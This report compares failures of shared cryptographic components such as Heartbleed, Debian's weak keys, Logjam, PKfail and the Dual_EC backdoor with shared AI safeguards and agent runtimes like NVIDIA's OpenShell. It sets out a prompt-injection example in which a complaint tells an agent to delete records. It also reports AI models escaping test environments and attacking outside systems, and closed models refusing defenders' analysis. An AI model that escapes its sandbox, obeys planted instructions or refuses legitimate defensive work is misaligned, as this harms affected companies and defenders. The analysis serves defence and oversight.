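Durumeric and colleagues thought that a code review would probably have caught the bug, but OpenSSL received "negligible support" even though most secure websites relied on it. In 2014 it had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. That April, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with money from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

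Two groups also made their own versions of the library. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD started LibreSSL and removed large amounts of old code, including Heartbeat. Google started BoringSSL for its own products and advised outsiders against depending on it. These projects made encryption software more varied, but both started from OpenSSL's code and so inherited any mistakes their developers did not find. Few companies besides Google could afford to maintain their own version.

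### Debian's weak keys: a safe original, altered

Debian is a free version of the Linux operating system and the basis for other systems, including Ubuntu. Its volunteers package software from thousands of projects and sometimes modify it. In September 2006, a change to Debian's copy of OpenSSL made the keys it generated easy to guess. Copies of OpenSSL without that change were unaffected.

A key is only secret if nobody can predict the random numbers used to make it. OpenSSL draws its random numbers from a pool of unpredictable data. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *When Private Keys are Public* (2009) that Debian's version added the length of each piece of data to the pool but not the data itself. Almost the only thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system gives to each running program. There were 32,768 possible process IDs, three relevant types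 of computer and three possible states of a certain file, so OpenSSL's usual key-making program could produce only 294,912 different keys of any given length. An attacker could generate them all within hours or days and then look up the private key of any server that used one.

The change began as a cleanup after Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, flagged two places in OpenSSL's code. Russ Cox's *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, written a week after the announcement, describes how the Debian maintainer misread them. Both places contained the same instruction. OpenSSL's developers had marked one as optional when using a similar tool, so it seemed reasonable to remove the other too. But the optional one was in the function that hands out random numbers, and the other was in the function that collects them.

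On 1 May 2006 the maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list, quoted the lines and asked what people thought about removing them. He said he had "no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator), but guessed that the pool might receive less randomness.

People disagreed afterwards about who was to blame. In *The perils of security tools*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, a writer who signed as ASK suggested that nobody at OpenSSL had bothered to check which code Roeckx meant. Andres P (2010), writing on a list for another Linux system, pointed out that Ulf Möller, an OpenSSL developer, had replied in favour of the change. On this view, a packager who has the original developers' approval has done all that can be expected. A developer on the OpenSSL side blamed distributors in general, saying they make software less secure by fixing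 problems that don't exist.

Each side has a point. Roeckx introduced his question as one about debugging, so a reader could easily have thought he wanted to silence a warning on a test machine, not change the keys of everyone who used Debian. But he asked the right people and told them what he didn't know. Nobody had the job of testing the altered version before it reached users, and ordinary tests might not have caught the fault, because a weak key works normally and looks like any other. The fault shows only when someone compares many keys or studies the code.

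A few people did notice something. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) describes coming across the fault nearly a year before it was announced and not reporting it. *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024) tells a similar story from March 2008, by an engineer at a hosting company. Luciano Bello identified the problem, and Debian announced it in May 2008, about 20 months after the change. When the previous section calculated how soon companies that share a filter would find a hole, it assumed that whoever notices a problem also reports it.

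The fault affected many programs besides web servers. The Debian Wiki lists remote login tools, mail servers, private networks and the anonymity network Tor. Repair was slow because each operator had to install the corrected software, make a new key and, for most websites, get a new certificate. Weak keys also stayed weak when copied to computers that had never run Debian.

Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers almost daily from the fourth day after the announcement and found 751 with weak keys, about 1.5%. Almost six months later, 30% of those vulnerable at the start still were. In 24 cases, a company that issues certificates had approved a new certificate for the same weak key. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 survey that found Debian's weak keys on 31,111 computers accepting remote logins, five years after the announcement.

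### Logjam: a default that was dangerous because it was common

Logjam concerned Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. They publicly agree on a large prime number p and a smaller number g. One computer picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The other does the same with its own secret number b. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and divides by p. Both get the same remainder, that of gᵃᵇ divided by p, which is their shared secret.

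With p = 23 and g = 5, for example, a computer whose secret is 6 sends 8, and one whose secret is 15 sends 19. Both then calculate the shared secret, which is 2. To find the shared secret, an eavesdropper has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is easy because there are only 22 possible remainders, few enough to list in a table. The same table works for every exchange that uses 23 and 5, so anyone who has it can break them all.

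Primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long, so a complete table is impossible. But the best known attack, the number field sieve, works similarly. Nearly all of its computation depends only on the prime and produces a large database, which a short final step uses to break a particular connection. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, tried this on 512-bit primes, which have about 155 digits. The preparation took a week for each prime, after which they could break a connection in about 70 seconds.

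An attacker with the researchers' equipment could break one connection to each of 10,000 servers in about 15 days if all the servers shared a 512-bit prime, but the preparation alone would take about 190 years if each server had its own.

Many servers shared a prime because it came with their software. Safe primes take some effort to generate, so programmers often copied one from a standard or wrote one into the code. In the 1990s, American export rules limited some encryption to 512-bit primes, and many servers still supported this weak mode long after the rules ended. Among the popular secure websites that supported it, 82% used the same prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server. Another 10% used the default prime from an Apache add-on, and the remaining 8% used 463 different primes.

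Modern browsers never requested the weak mode, but Adrian and colleagues found a protocol flaw that let an attacker who controlled the connection make the server use it, while the browser proceeded as if it had negotiated ordinary encryption. The attack, which they named Logjam and made public in May 2015, worked against 8.4% of secure sites in the top million.

They also estimated what would happen if a government did the preparation for primes of 1,024 bits, which were then in ordinary use. By their later estimate, special hardware costing about $13 million could prepare for one such prime in a year. Their scans from early 2015 give the share of servers whose connections an eavesdropper could then decrypt just by listening:

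| Servers | Share exposed by breaking one 1,024-bit prime |
|---|---|
| Secure websites in the top million | 17.9% |
| Virtual private networks (VPNs) using the older IKEv1 protocol | 66.1% |
| Servers for remote login (SSH) | 25.7% |

One prime accounts for both the VPN and login servers, and a different one accounts for the websites. Adrian and colleagues argue that leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's decryption of VPN traffic are consistent with such an attack, but they accept that the agency may have used another method.

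Mathematicians already knew that one round of preparation could serve for many attacks, but according to Adrian and colleagues, the people who built and ran the systems apparently didn't. Using the built-in prime looked harmless for any single server, because attacking a 1,024-bit prime took far too much computation to be worthwhile for one company's traffic, and it became worthwhile only because millions of servers used the same prime.

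The researchers saw no disadvantage in servers sharing a prime that is strong enough, and recommended primes of at least 2,048 bits or a newer form of the method based on elliptic curves. A shared number also has to come from someone trustworthy, as users of the Dual_EC random number generator learned. The major browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes, which protected their users even on websites whose operators did nothing. This blocked the 512-bit attack, but the common 1,024-bit primes took longer to phase out.

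### PKfail: an example shipped as a product

When a computer starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks that nobody has tampered with the first programs it runs. It accepts only programs approved by a chain of keys, with the Platform Key at the top. Whoever holds the private half of that key can add their own approvals. The company that makes the computer is supposed to generate the key and guard it.

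Most computer makers do not write all of their own firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. Specialist suppliers such as American Megatrends International (AMI) provide a reference implementation, working code that shows how to carry out a specification, and the computer makers adapt it. AMI's code included a test Platform Key named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". AMI expected its customers to replace the key, but many of them shipped computers with it still in the firmware.

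The security company Binarly noticed the problem in 2024, when it found the private half of one test key in source code leaked on GitHub. A four-character password protected the key. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports a search of tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. More than 10% contained an untrusted test key. These images belonged to almost 850 kinds of device from companies including Acer, Dell, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, and dated from May 2012 to June 2024. The same key turned up in gaming laptops and server motherboards.

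Binarly sells a tool that finds such faults, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But it published the list of devices, and several manufacturers confirmed the problem. It also opened a free website where anyone could upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or 7.8%, had a test key. The affected images included firmware from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. People who upload firmware may already suspect a problem, but the share is close to the 8% that Binarly had found among images from the previous four years.

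An attacker needs a high level of access to a computer to use the leaked key. With that access, the attacker can install malicious software that runs before the operating system and may remain after the system is reinstalled.

The fault was publicly known long before 2024. It received an official vulnerability number in 2016, and in 2019 a service that distributes firmware updates for Linux began searching for the words "DO NOT TRUST", but the search missed keys in compressed files. In Binarly's data, the number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020, then rose again.

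CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), an advisory from an American centre that coordinates reports of security faults, notes that nothing in the process automatically stopped a test key from reaching a finished product. The warning was in the key's name, so only someone who looked would see it. The advisory lists AMI as "Not Affected", with the explanation that it provides test keys for development, not production. Intel replied that it no longer supported its affected products. Phoenix, one of AMI's competitors, said that every firmware supplier had at some time had a customer who failed to replace the test keys.

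The publicity in 2024 had more effect than the warning in 2016. In May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani reported in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that they had found no affected devices among those released so far that year. Older machines still need an update, if their maker has issued one. Matrosov and Pagani also describe Google's separate discovery that some AMD processors relied on an example key printed in a US government publication.

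### Four ways a shared default goes wrong

The four faults entered at different points between the upstream developer and the finished product, so different people had to prevent or repair them.

| Case | What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | The original had a flaw, and everyone who used it inherited the flaw | Review of the original |
| Debian | The original was safe, but a distributor's change made it unsafe | Review of the altered version |
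| Logjam | The default seemed adequate for one server, but its popularity made it worth attacking | A stronger default, or many different ones |
| PKfail | Manufacturers shipped an example as part of the product | An automatic check before release |

Each of these cases has a likely counterpart among AI safeguards. For Heartbleed, it is a released guard model that fails to recognise some form of grooming. The Heartbleed figures suggest that large companies would install a corrected version within days and that some small ones would take months.

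A policy edit can resemble the Debian change. Suppose the makers of a homework assistant find that OpenAI's policy on violent content blocks too many history questions, and they delete a sentence that seems redundant. The filter still runs and now lets history questions through, so the edit looks like a success. If the deleted sentence also covered threats between pupils, they won't discover the gap unless they test for threats. OpenAI sensibly advises rerunning the test examples after every change, but this only catches the problem if the examples cover whatever the deleted sentence did.

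The AI counterpart to Logjam is a guard model that is good enough when one product uses it but not when several hundred do, because breaking it then becomes worth an attacker's effort. A developer who judges the model only by its performance in one product will miss this risk, just as the operators of individual servers did.

Example policies are easy to mistake for finished ones. A hurried developer could ship Triton AI's one-sentence example about secret keys as a product's whole policy. OpenAI called its teen policies a starting point, but PKfail suggests that such labels have little effect on people who don't read them. A software check would be more reliable. *Standard PKC Test Keys* (2024) proposes that everyone use the same published test keys, so that programs and certificate issuers can recognise and reject them. Makers of AI safeguards could similarly mark example policies and have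 their libraries block marked policies from running in live products.

### What sharing made easier

These cases are all failures, so they make sharing code look worse than it is. Nobody keeps similar records of the encryption code that companies wrote for themselves, and its faults could go unnoticed for years because few outsiders had a reason to look.

OpenSSL did get that attention, though rather late. Two organisations that weren't responsible for the library found Heartbleed independently, within two weeks of each other. The fix took a few lines of code, and one release made it available to everyone. If each of the 44 affected sites in the top 100 had written its own encryption, each would have had to find and fix its own mistakes.

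Uniform faults are also easier to detect. Debian's altered library could produce only a limited set of keys for each program, so Debian could publish lists of the weak keys and tools to check for them. Programs that drew random numbers in a different order produced different keys and needed separate lists. Similarly, a search for a few words could identify most computers affected by PKfail.

Variety protected some people from Heartbleed. Websites that used Microsoft's web server or another encryption library mostly escaped it, so at least 45% of popular secure sites were never exposed. But these alternatives were also shared products with professional developers behind them. The comparison therefore supports having several well-maintained libraries, but gives little support for every company writing its own.

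Matrosov and Pagani describe a similar choice for firmware keys. They counted six Platform Keys across Acer's firmware and 154 across Lenovo's. A company with few keys can guard them more easily, but if one leaks, it has to update more devices. Using many keys limits the damage from each leak but gives the company more to keep track of.

Shared code benefits from expert review only if somebody does the reviewing. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for two years, and the thousands of companies that relied on OpenSSL could each assume that others were checking it. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had to raise money for work that all of them had an interest in. Most released AI safeguards start from a better position, because their developers include companies such as OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, which have far more money than OpenSSL had. But even a rich company can lose interest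 in a product that earns it nothing and stop maintaining it.

### Where the comparison with AI safeguards breaks down

Encryption protocols have exact specifications. Heartbeat's specification requires a computer to discard a message whose stated length is too large, so anyone could show that OpenSSL was wrong, and the same correction was right for every user. "Graphic violent content" has no such exact definition. If OpenAI changed its policy to allow battlefield scenes from novels, the filter might work better for a homework assistant but worse for a forum used by 13-year-olds. Being able to fix a fault once for everyone is therefore a weaker reason to share a filter than to share an encryption library.

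Another difference is that every guard model misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, whereas a correct encryption library works on every message. Developers cannot fix most of these errors by adding a line of code and may have to retrain the model, which can improve its results on one kind of request and worsen them on another. A downstream developer therefore has good reason to test a new version before installing it, which delays repairs.

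Many encryption faults are more damaging than a filter's mistakes. One weak key can expose everything a server sends. When a guard model misses a request, the chatbot may still refuse because of its own training, and the next request may not get through.

Finally, developers are under less pressure to share filters than to share encryption protocols. Two computers can communicate securely only if they support the same protocol and the same kinds of key, which pushes everyone towards a few standard choices. Chatbots don't need compatible filters, so a developer can replace a guard model or add a second one without consulting anyone else.

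## Case histories: who gains control of a shared standard

Heartbleed, Debian's weak keys and the forgotten test keys were accidents that benefited only the attackers who found the flaws. A shared component can also go wrong because the people who control it want something its users do not. Standards capture is when a party controls a shared standard and shapes it to its own interest.

Nearly every standard suits its author. A company that turns its own product into a standard has working code and trained staff from the first day, while its competitors have neither. This advantage becomes capture when whoever controls the standard makes choices that other users would reject if they understood them, and those users can't easily undo the choices or leave. It isn't capture if the design also serves the others and they can change it or drop it. For example, OpenAI wrote its teen policies in a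 form that suits its own guard model, but a developer can paste them into another company's model and rewrite every line.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

One of the best-documented cases is a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, supplied it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency.

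A computer can gather only a little true randomness, so it uses a generator to stretch that into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time a program requests a random number, the generator calculates it from the state and then updates the state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later number. Encryption programs send some of their random numbers openly and keep others as secret keys, so nobody should be able to work out the state from a public number.

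Dual EC used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve on which adding two points gives another point. If the state was s, Dual EC added s copies of Q together and released most of the horizontal coordinate of the result, sQ. It then calculated sP the same way and used that point's horizontal coordinate as the next state.

The weakness is that P is a multiple of Q, so P = dQ for some number d. Someone who knows d can take the point sQ from a public output and multiply it by d to get dsQ, which equals sP and reveals the next state.

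The same trick works with ordinary remainders, using powers in place of multiples. Suppose the generator takes remainders after dividing by 23, and its constants are Q = 5 and P = 10. If the state is 15, the output is the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The next state is the remainder of 10¹⁵, which is 5, so the next output is the remainder of 5⁵, which is 20. The designer chose 10 because it is the remainder of 5³, so the secret d is 3. On seeing the output 19, the designer calculates the remainder of 19³, which is 5, the next state. The designer can then predict the 20 and every later number.

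With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trial and error. Dual EC's numbers were at least 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate d from P and Q at that size. But whoever chooses the constants can pick d first and work out P from it. Dual EC dropped 16 bits from each output, but an attacker would have to try at most 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. An honest designer would have thrown d away, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen write in *Dual EC* (2015), but users couldn't check. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving Q through a public procedure that left d unknown to everyone.

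### The route through NIST

Bernstein and colleagues reconstructed the history partly from internal NIST documents, some released under freedom-of-information law. The official documents of the time did not name the NSA as the designer. John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, wrote in an internal draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for someone with the right mathematics, such as "one of the NSA guys", to check the text.

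In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. An attacker would need that private key. Johnson added that Q could have come from a neutral method, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and barred him from discussing it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't seen in 2004 why this mattered.

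The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was already working on a random-number standard that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted on the 2003 draft approved it. The United States objected to the whole draft and attached a 153-page replacement containing Dual EC, which ISO included in its 2005 standard.

Several people noticed problems before NIST finished its own version. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the back door by January 2005, when they applied for a patent on ways to use or avoid it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the back door to an American standards committee the same year. In March 2006, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper on a different fault, that the generator's numbers were measurably uneven. Two Dutch researchers improved on Gjøsteen's attack in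 May and called the generator insecure. NIST published the standard in June with Dual EC unchanged.

NIST did add an appendix with instructions for generating one's own P and Q. But it recommended against doing so, and a product with its own constants could not pass the government's certification tests. Bernstein and colleagues attribute this outcome to the NSA, although the NSA had told the committee that letting other users choose their own constants would be reasonable. Because American government agencies generally have to buy certified encryption, a supplier who used its own constants would have lost a large customer.

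In August 2007, Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, described the possible back door at a large public conference. Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised people not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had, or would ever have, the secret numbers, and left Dual EC in the standard.

### How an unattractive option became a default

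NIST's standard offered four generators, and Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the others. Schneier thought it was too slow for anyone to use willingly. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that he had expected nobody else to use it because it was so slow.

Most users never made that choice. RSA Security sold BSAFE, an encryption library that other companies built into their products, and made Dual EC its default generator. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that set this default. RSA denied the report, according to Silicon UK's *NIST Stops Recommending Controversial Random Number Generator*. Developers who installed BSAFE and changed nothing got the slowest and most distrusted of the four generators.

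OpenSSL's certified version also included Dual EC, but only as an option, and a bug made the library fail its self-test whenever someone selected that option. Bernstein and colleagues reasonably guess that nobody ever used it there, since nobody had reported the bug.

To test how practical the back door was, Bernstein, his colleagues and other researchers replaced the constants in four versions of these libraries with ones whose d they knew. They then attacked test connections with a cluster of 16 processors. One version of BSAFE took less than three seconds to break and another about an hour. Microsoft's library took between one and three hours, depending on how much traffic the attacker had seen. Someone with d could also decrypt recorded conversations from years earlier.

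In September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the *New York Times*, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. These reports led NIST to advise against Dual EC, and RSA did the same a few weeks later, as Threatpost reported. NIST left the generator out of a draft revision in April 2014 and out of the final version in 2015. The affair also led NIST to review how it develops encryption standards.

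Nobody outside the NSA has published d or shown that the agency used it against a particular target. Bernstein and colleagues are also outspoken critics of the agency, and George gives a more innocent explanation, that the NSA wanted to use the generator itself with these constants and had no objection if others chose their own. That doesn't explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer way to generate Q, or why certification required the NSA's constants. Those two facts, documented in emails and published rules, make this a convincing case of capture even if the NSA never paid RSA.

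### The AES competition

NIST had chosen its main encryption method very differently a few years earlier. In 1997, it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a cipher for the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. Fifteen designs entered the first round in 1998, and their designers had to publish them in full and explain their decisions. Over the next two years, the competing teams and many outsiders tried to break the ciphers and presented their results at public conferences. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999 and in October 2000 picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the official standard in 2001, and most encrypted web traffic now relies on it.

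NIST also published Dual EC in full, so publication alone does not explain the difference. In the AES competition, rival designers had a strong motive to find faults and about two years to look for them. NIST also had other good ciphers, so it could easily have dropped a doubtful one. The draft containing Dual EC was open for comment for six and a half weeks, and NIST relied on the designer's own employer to judge the mathematics.

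Competitions are slow, though, and they suit problems that don't change. Every AES candidate had to do the same exactly specified job. The software around AI agents changes from month to month, so a four-year public contest would produce a standard for products that no longer exist. NIST also adopted Dual EC after running its exemplary AES competition, so an organisation's good record with one standard is weak evidence of how well it will handle the next.

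### What OpenShell enforces

OpenShell, the agent runtime that NVIDIA released in March 2026, is the clearest current candidate in AI for this kind of scrutiny. NVIDIA makes most of the chips that run large AI models. The title of an analyst's note published the week of the release, Ashley's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (2026), continues with the question "Open Standard or Product Launch?"

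OpenShell controls what an agent can reach, regardless of what the agent intends. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four parts:

- The sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent runs. It limits the files and networks the agent can use, and the limits also apply to any program the agent writes or starts.
- The supervisor sits outside the agent's workload and checks each outgoing request against the operator's policy. It also holds the real passwords and adds them only to requests that have passed the checks.
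- The gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes at once.
- The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more than the operator intended. If it does, the prover gives an example of an action that goes too far.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to summarise customer complaints, and the policy lets it read the complaints system but not write to it. A customer hides an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to delete all the records, and the agent tries to do so. The supervisor blocks the request because it allows reading but not deleting through that connection. OpenShell only has to detect a forbidden action, which is much easier to define than the hidden instruction a guard model would have had to detect. But OpenShell controls access and doesn't check the quality of the summaries, so if the same complaint had led the agent to write a false summary, the summary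 would have gone through.

On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA presented a larger design, the Open Agent Safety Platform. It runs OpenShell on NVIDIA's Vera processors and adds a monitor called Sentry. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate NVIDIA chip that handles a server's network traffic. In NVIDIA's large Vera Rubin systems, this chip is on the only path between the agent's computer and the AI model.

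There is a good security reason to supervise agents from a second chip, and it also gives customers a reason to buy another one from NVIDIA. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the computer may also be able to switch off the software supervising it there, but a second chip can keep watching the traffic and enforcing the rules. NVIDIA (2026) justified the platform by citing recent reports from leading AI developers of agents that had escaped their test environments.

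### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open security tools for AI. About two dozen organisations joined at the start, including Microsoft, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects and had organised funding for OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Membership passed 120 within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by then, and The Stack reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were still not members.

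Commercial interests partly explain who joined the Open Secure AI Alliance and who didn't. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that only they control, while NVIDIA gains from every additional model that needs chips. The alliance also takes a political position. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asked governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warned against blanket restrictions on them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that powerful open models are harder to control because nobody can recall them. This disagreement explains OpenAI's and Google's absence less well, since both had just signed an industry letter in favour of open models.

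The launch followed an incident, disclosed by OpenAI on 21 July, in which its models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but commercial closed models refused, apparently because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to go through more than 17,000 actions. NVIDIA took this as evidence that defenders need tools they can run themselves, and its case on that point is strong.

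On 4 August, alliance members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it with the confidential system through which American aviation staff report mistakes and near misses to NASA. A company whose agent had escaped, or nearly escaped, would report the incident in confidence. SAFE would warn others affected, look for recurring failures, and use them to develop advice, tests and ready-made configurations that anyone could use. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the draft, which recommends that no single vendor control the findings.

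SAFE could address a problem in the Debian case, where people noticed the fault and told nobody. But its value depends on who reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their models had attacked outside systems during tests, and neither belonged to the alliance that wanted to collect such reports.

On 2 September, the alliance moved under the governance of the Linux Foundation. The next day, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The purchase would put two of the five companies that led the SAFE draft under the same owner. It would also give NVIDIA the site from which many developers download guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model maker and would not require NVIDIA's hardware. His position gives the promise weight,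 but it is NVIDIA's promise about its own conduct.

### Could NVIDIA steer the standard?

The worry is that agent security will gradually come to mean whatever NVIDIA's products do. NVIDIA could bring this about openly, by writing new OpenShell features for its own chips first and leaving support for other chips to volunteers. SAFE could also contribute to it while giving good advice. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation*, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking network access by default, independent checks on isolation and real-time monitoring of actions. These are sensible precautions, but they also describe OpenShell and Sentry fairly well. Publishing them as general requirements would merely suit NVIDIA, whereas publishing ready-made policies that only OpenShell can read would force competitors to copy NVIDIA's design or do without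 the policies.

OpenShell's code is open to inspection, so NVIDIA cannot easily hide a secret like d in software that others read and rebuild. This openness protects against sabotage, but it protects less well against favouritism, which can be visible to everyone. Cryptographers could read all of the Dual EC standard and still couldn't get it withdrawn for years.

Users can also fork the code, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. The threat of a fork may restrain NVIDIA even if nobody carries it out, since NVIDIA would lose influence over anyone who left. But, as with OpenSSL, few companies could afford to maintain their own version. A fork of OpenShell would include only the software, so its developers would also need another company's chip to replace BlueField-4 and the code to make it work.

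The third protection, neutral governance, does not cover everything people associate with the alliance. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance, but almost four weeks later NVIDIA's announcement of the Open Agent Safety Platform still linked to OpenShell in NVIDIA's own GitHub account. NVIDIA may not make decisions about OpenShell alone, since Red Hat describes itself as a key contributor and companies often keep a project in their own account while outsiders help to run it. But a neutral board for SAFE would not by itself give anybody a vote on OpenShell. Even when a project has a neutral board, whoever pays the most programmers tends to set its direction.

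NVIDIA also has reasons to keep OpenShell useful on other companies' equipment. It sells more chips if businesses trust agents enough to use them widely, and a runtime that works badly on other systems would attract fewer of the partners NVIDIA wants. NVIDIA says that OpenShell can run open or closed models on local machines and in various clouds. Other chip makers have their own projects. AMD, Intel and Microsoft back TRACE, a specification for hardware-based evidence of what AI agents did while running, which the Linux Foundation took in in August 2026. Intel also belongs to the alliance, but AMD, NVIDIA's closest rival in AI chips, is not on NVIDIA's list of partners.

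On the evidence so far, OpenShell is becoming a standard that suits its author, and nothing comparable to the NSA's conduct has come to light. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA named ten American organisations that had adopted it, including IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow, in the same press release that introduced a new NVIDIA server. But OpenShell is still very new, and most opportunities for capture come later, when many products depend on it and switching is hard.

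### Evidence that would show capture

| Question | Evidence of capture | Evidence against it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes? | NVIDIA alone decides, and turns down changes that help its rivals | Several companies share the decision and give their reasons in public | The code is in NVIDIA's account, with outside contributors |
| Does other hardware work equally well? | Protections that could run on any chip run only on NVIDIA's | Other chip makers can connect their own monitors to OpenShell | The software runs on many systems, and Sentry runs on BlueField-4 |
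| Who can leave? | Policies, certificates or contracts tie users to OpenShell | A user can move to another runtime without rewriting everything | The licence allows forks, and adoption is recent |

Outsiders could collect much of this evidence from OpenShell's public record of proposed changes. They could compare how often the project accepts changes from NVIDIA's employees and from others, and how long each group waits. The most informative cases would be changes that help a competitor and harm NVIDIA only by removing an advantage. Internal motives are harder to establish, because journalists and researchers could demand emails from NIST, a public agency, but not from a private company. Requiring maintainers to explain refusals in public would partly make up for this lack of access.

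To test whether OpenShell works better on NVIDIA's hardware, someone would have to run the same escape attempts against it on NVIDIA's machines and on others, and record how many it stops and how much it slows the agent down. Better results on NVIDIA's machines would not be enough to show capture, because NVIDIA may have built a better chip. It would matter more whether a competitor could match those results. If NVIDIA publishes how OpenShell connects to Sentry in enough detail for AMD or Intel to build an equivalent, those companies can compete on the quality of their chips. Otherwise, customers who want the full protection have only one supplier.

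The freedom to leave a standard is easy to overestimate, as the option to choose one's own P and Q showed. A small company can legally replace OpenShell at any time. But if its insurer covers only agents that run in OpenShell, or a large customer requires OpenShell by name in its contracts, the company will stay even when a competitor offers something safer. Insurers and customers can avoid this by specifying what the runtime must do, such as denying network access by default and keeping passwords away from the agent, and accepting any product that passes the same tests.

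## Measured spread: word lists, training data and filters

The risks of sharing a safeguard depend partly on how many products rely on it. That number is hard to establish, because a chatbot's refusal doesn't reveal which filter caused it. Training data and downloadable models are better documented, because some developers publish how they cleaned their data, and Hugging Face records downloads and which models were built from others. Researchers have used these records to trace a few safeguards from their makers to later users.

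### A word list for search suggestions

In 2012, the stock-photo company Shutterstock published *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, a list of words it didn't want its search box to suggest. The company describes the choice as subjective and gives the question behind it: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) counts 403 words in the version it uses. A mistake on the list does little harm in search suggestions, because someone who wants to search for "sex education" can still type the whole phrase.

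Google researchers then used the list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They started with pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had gathered in April 2019, and discarded fragments, placeholder text and anything that was probably not English. They also discarded every page that contained any word on the list.

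*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made in the same way but without the word list. The list removed 8% of the pages, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. On average, the discarded pages were more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a single listed word was enough to remove a page and a long page has more chances to contain one, whatever it is about.

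The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages and used software to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 kinds of words about identity, such as religion, race and gender. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample that the researchers read, most of the discarded pages were the kind of text the list targets, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

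The differences between dialects were larger. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and American census data. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model built for tweets may misjudge web pages, and it may have classified some pages as African American English partly because they contained swear words. The list explains only part of the shortage of such pages. African American English made up 0.07% of C4, and would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, judging by the removal rate.

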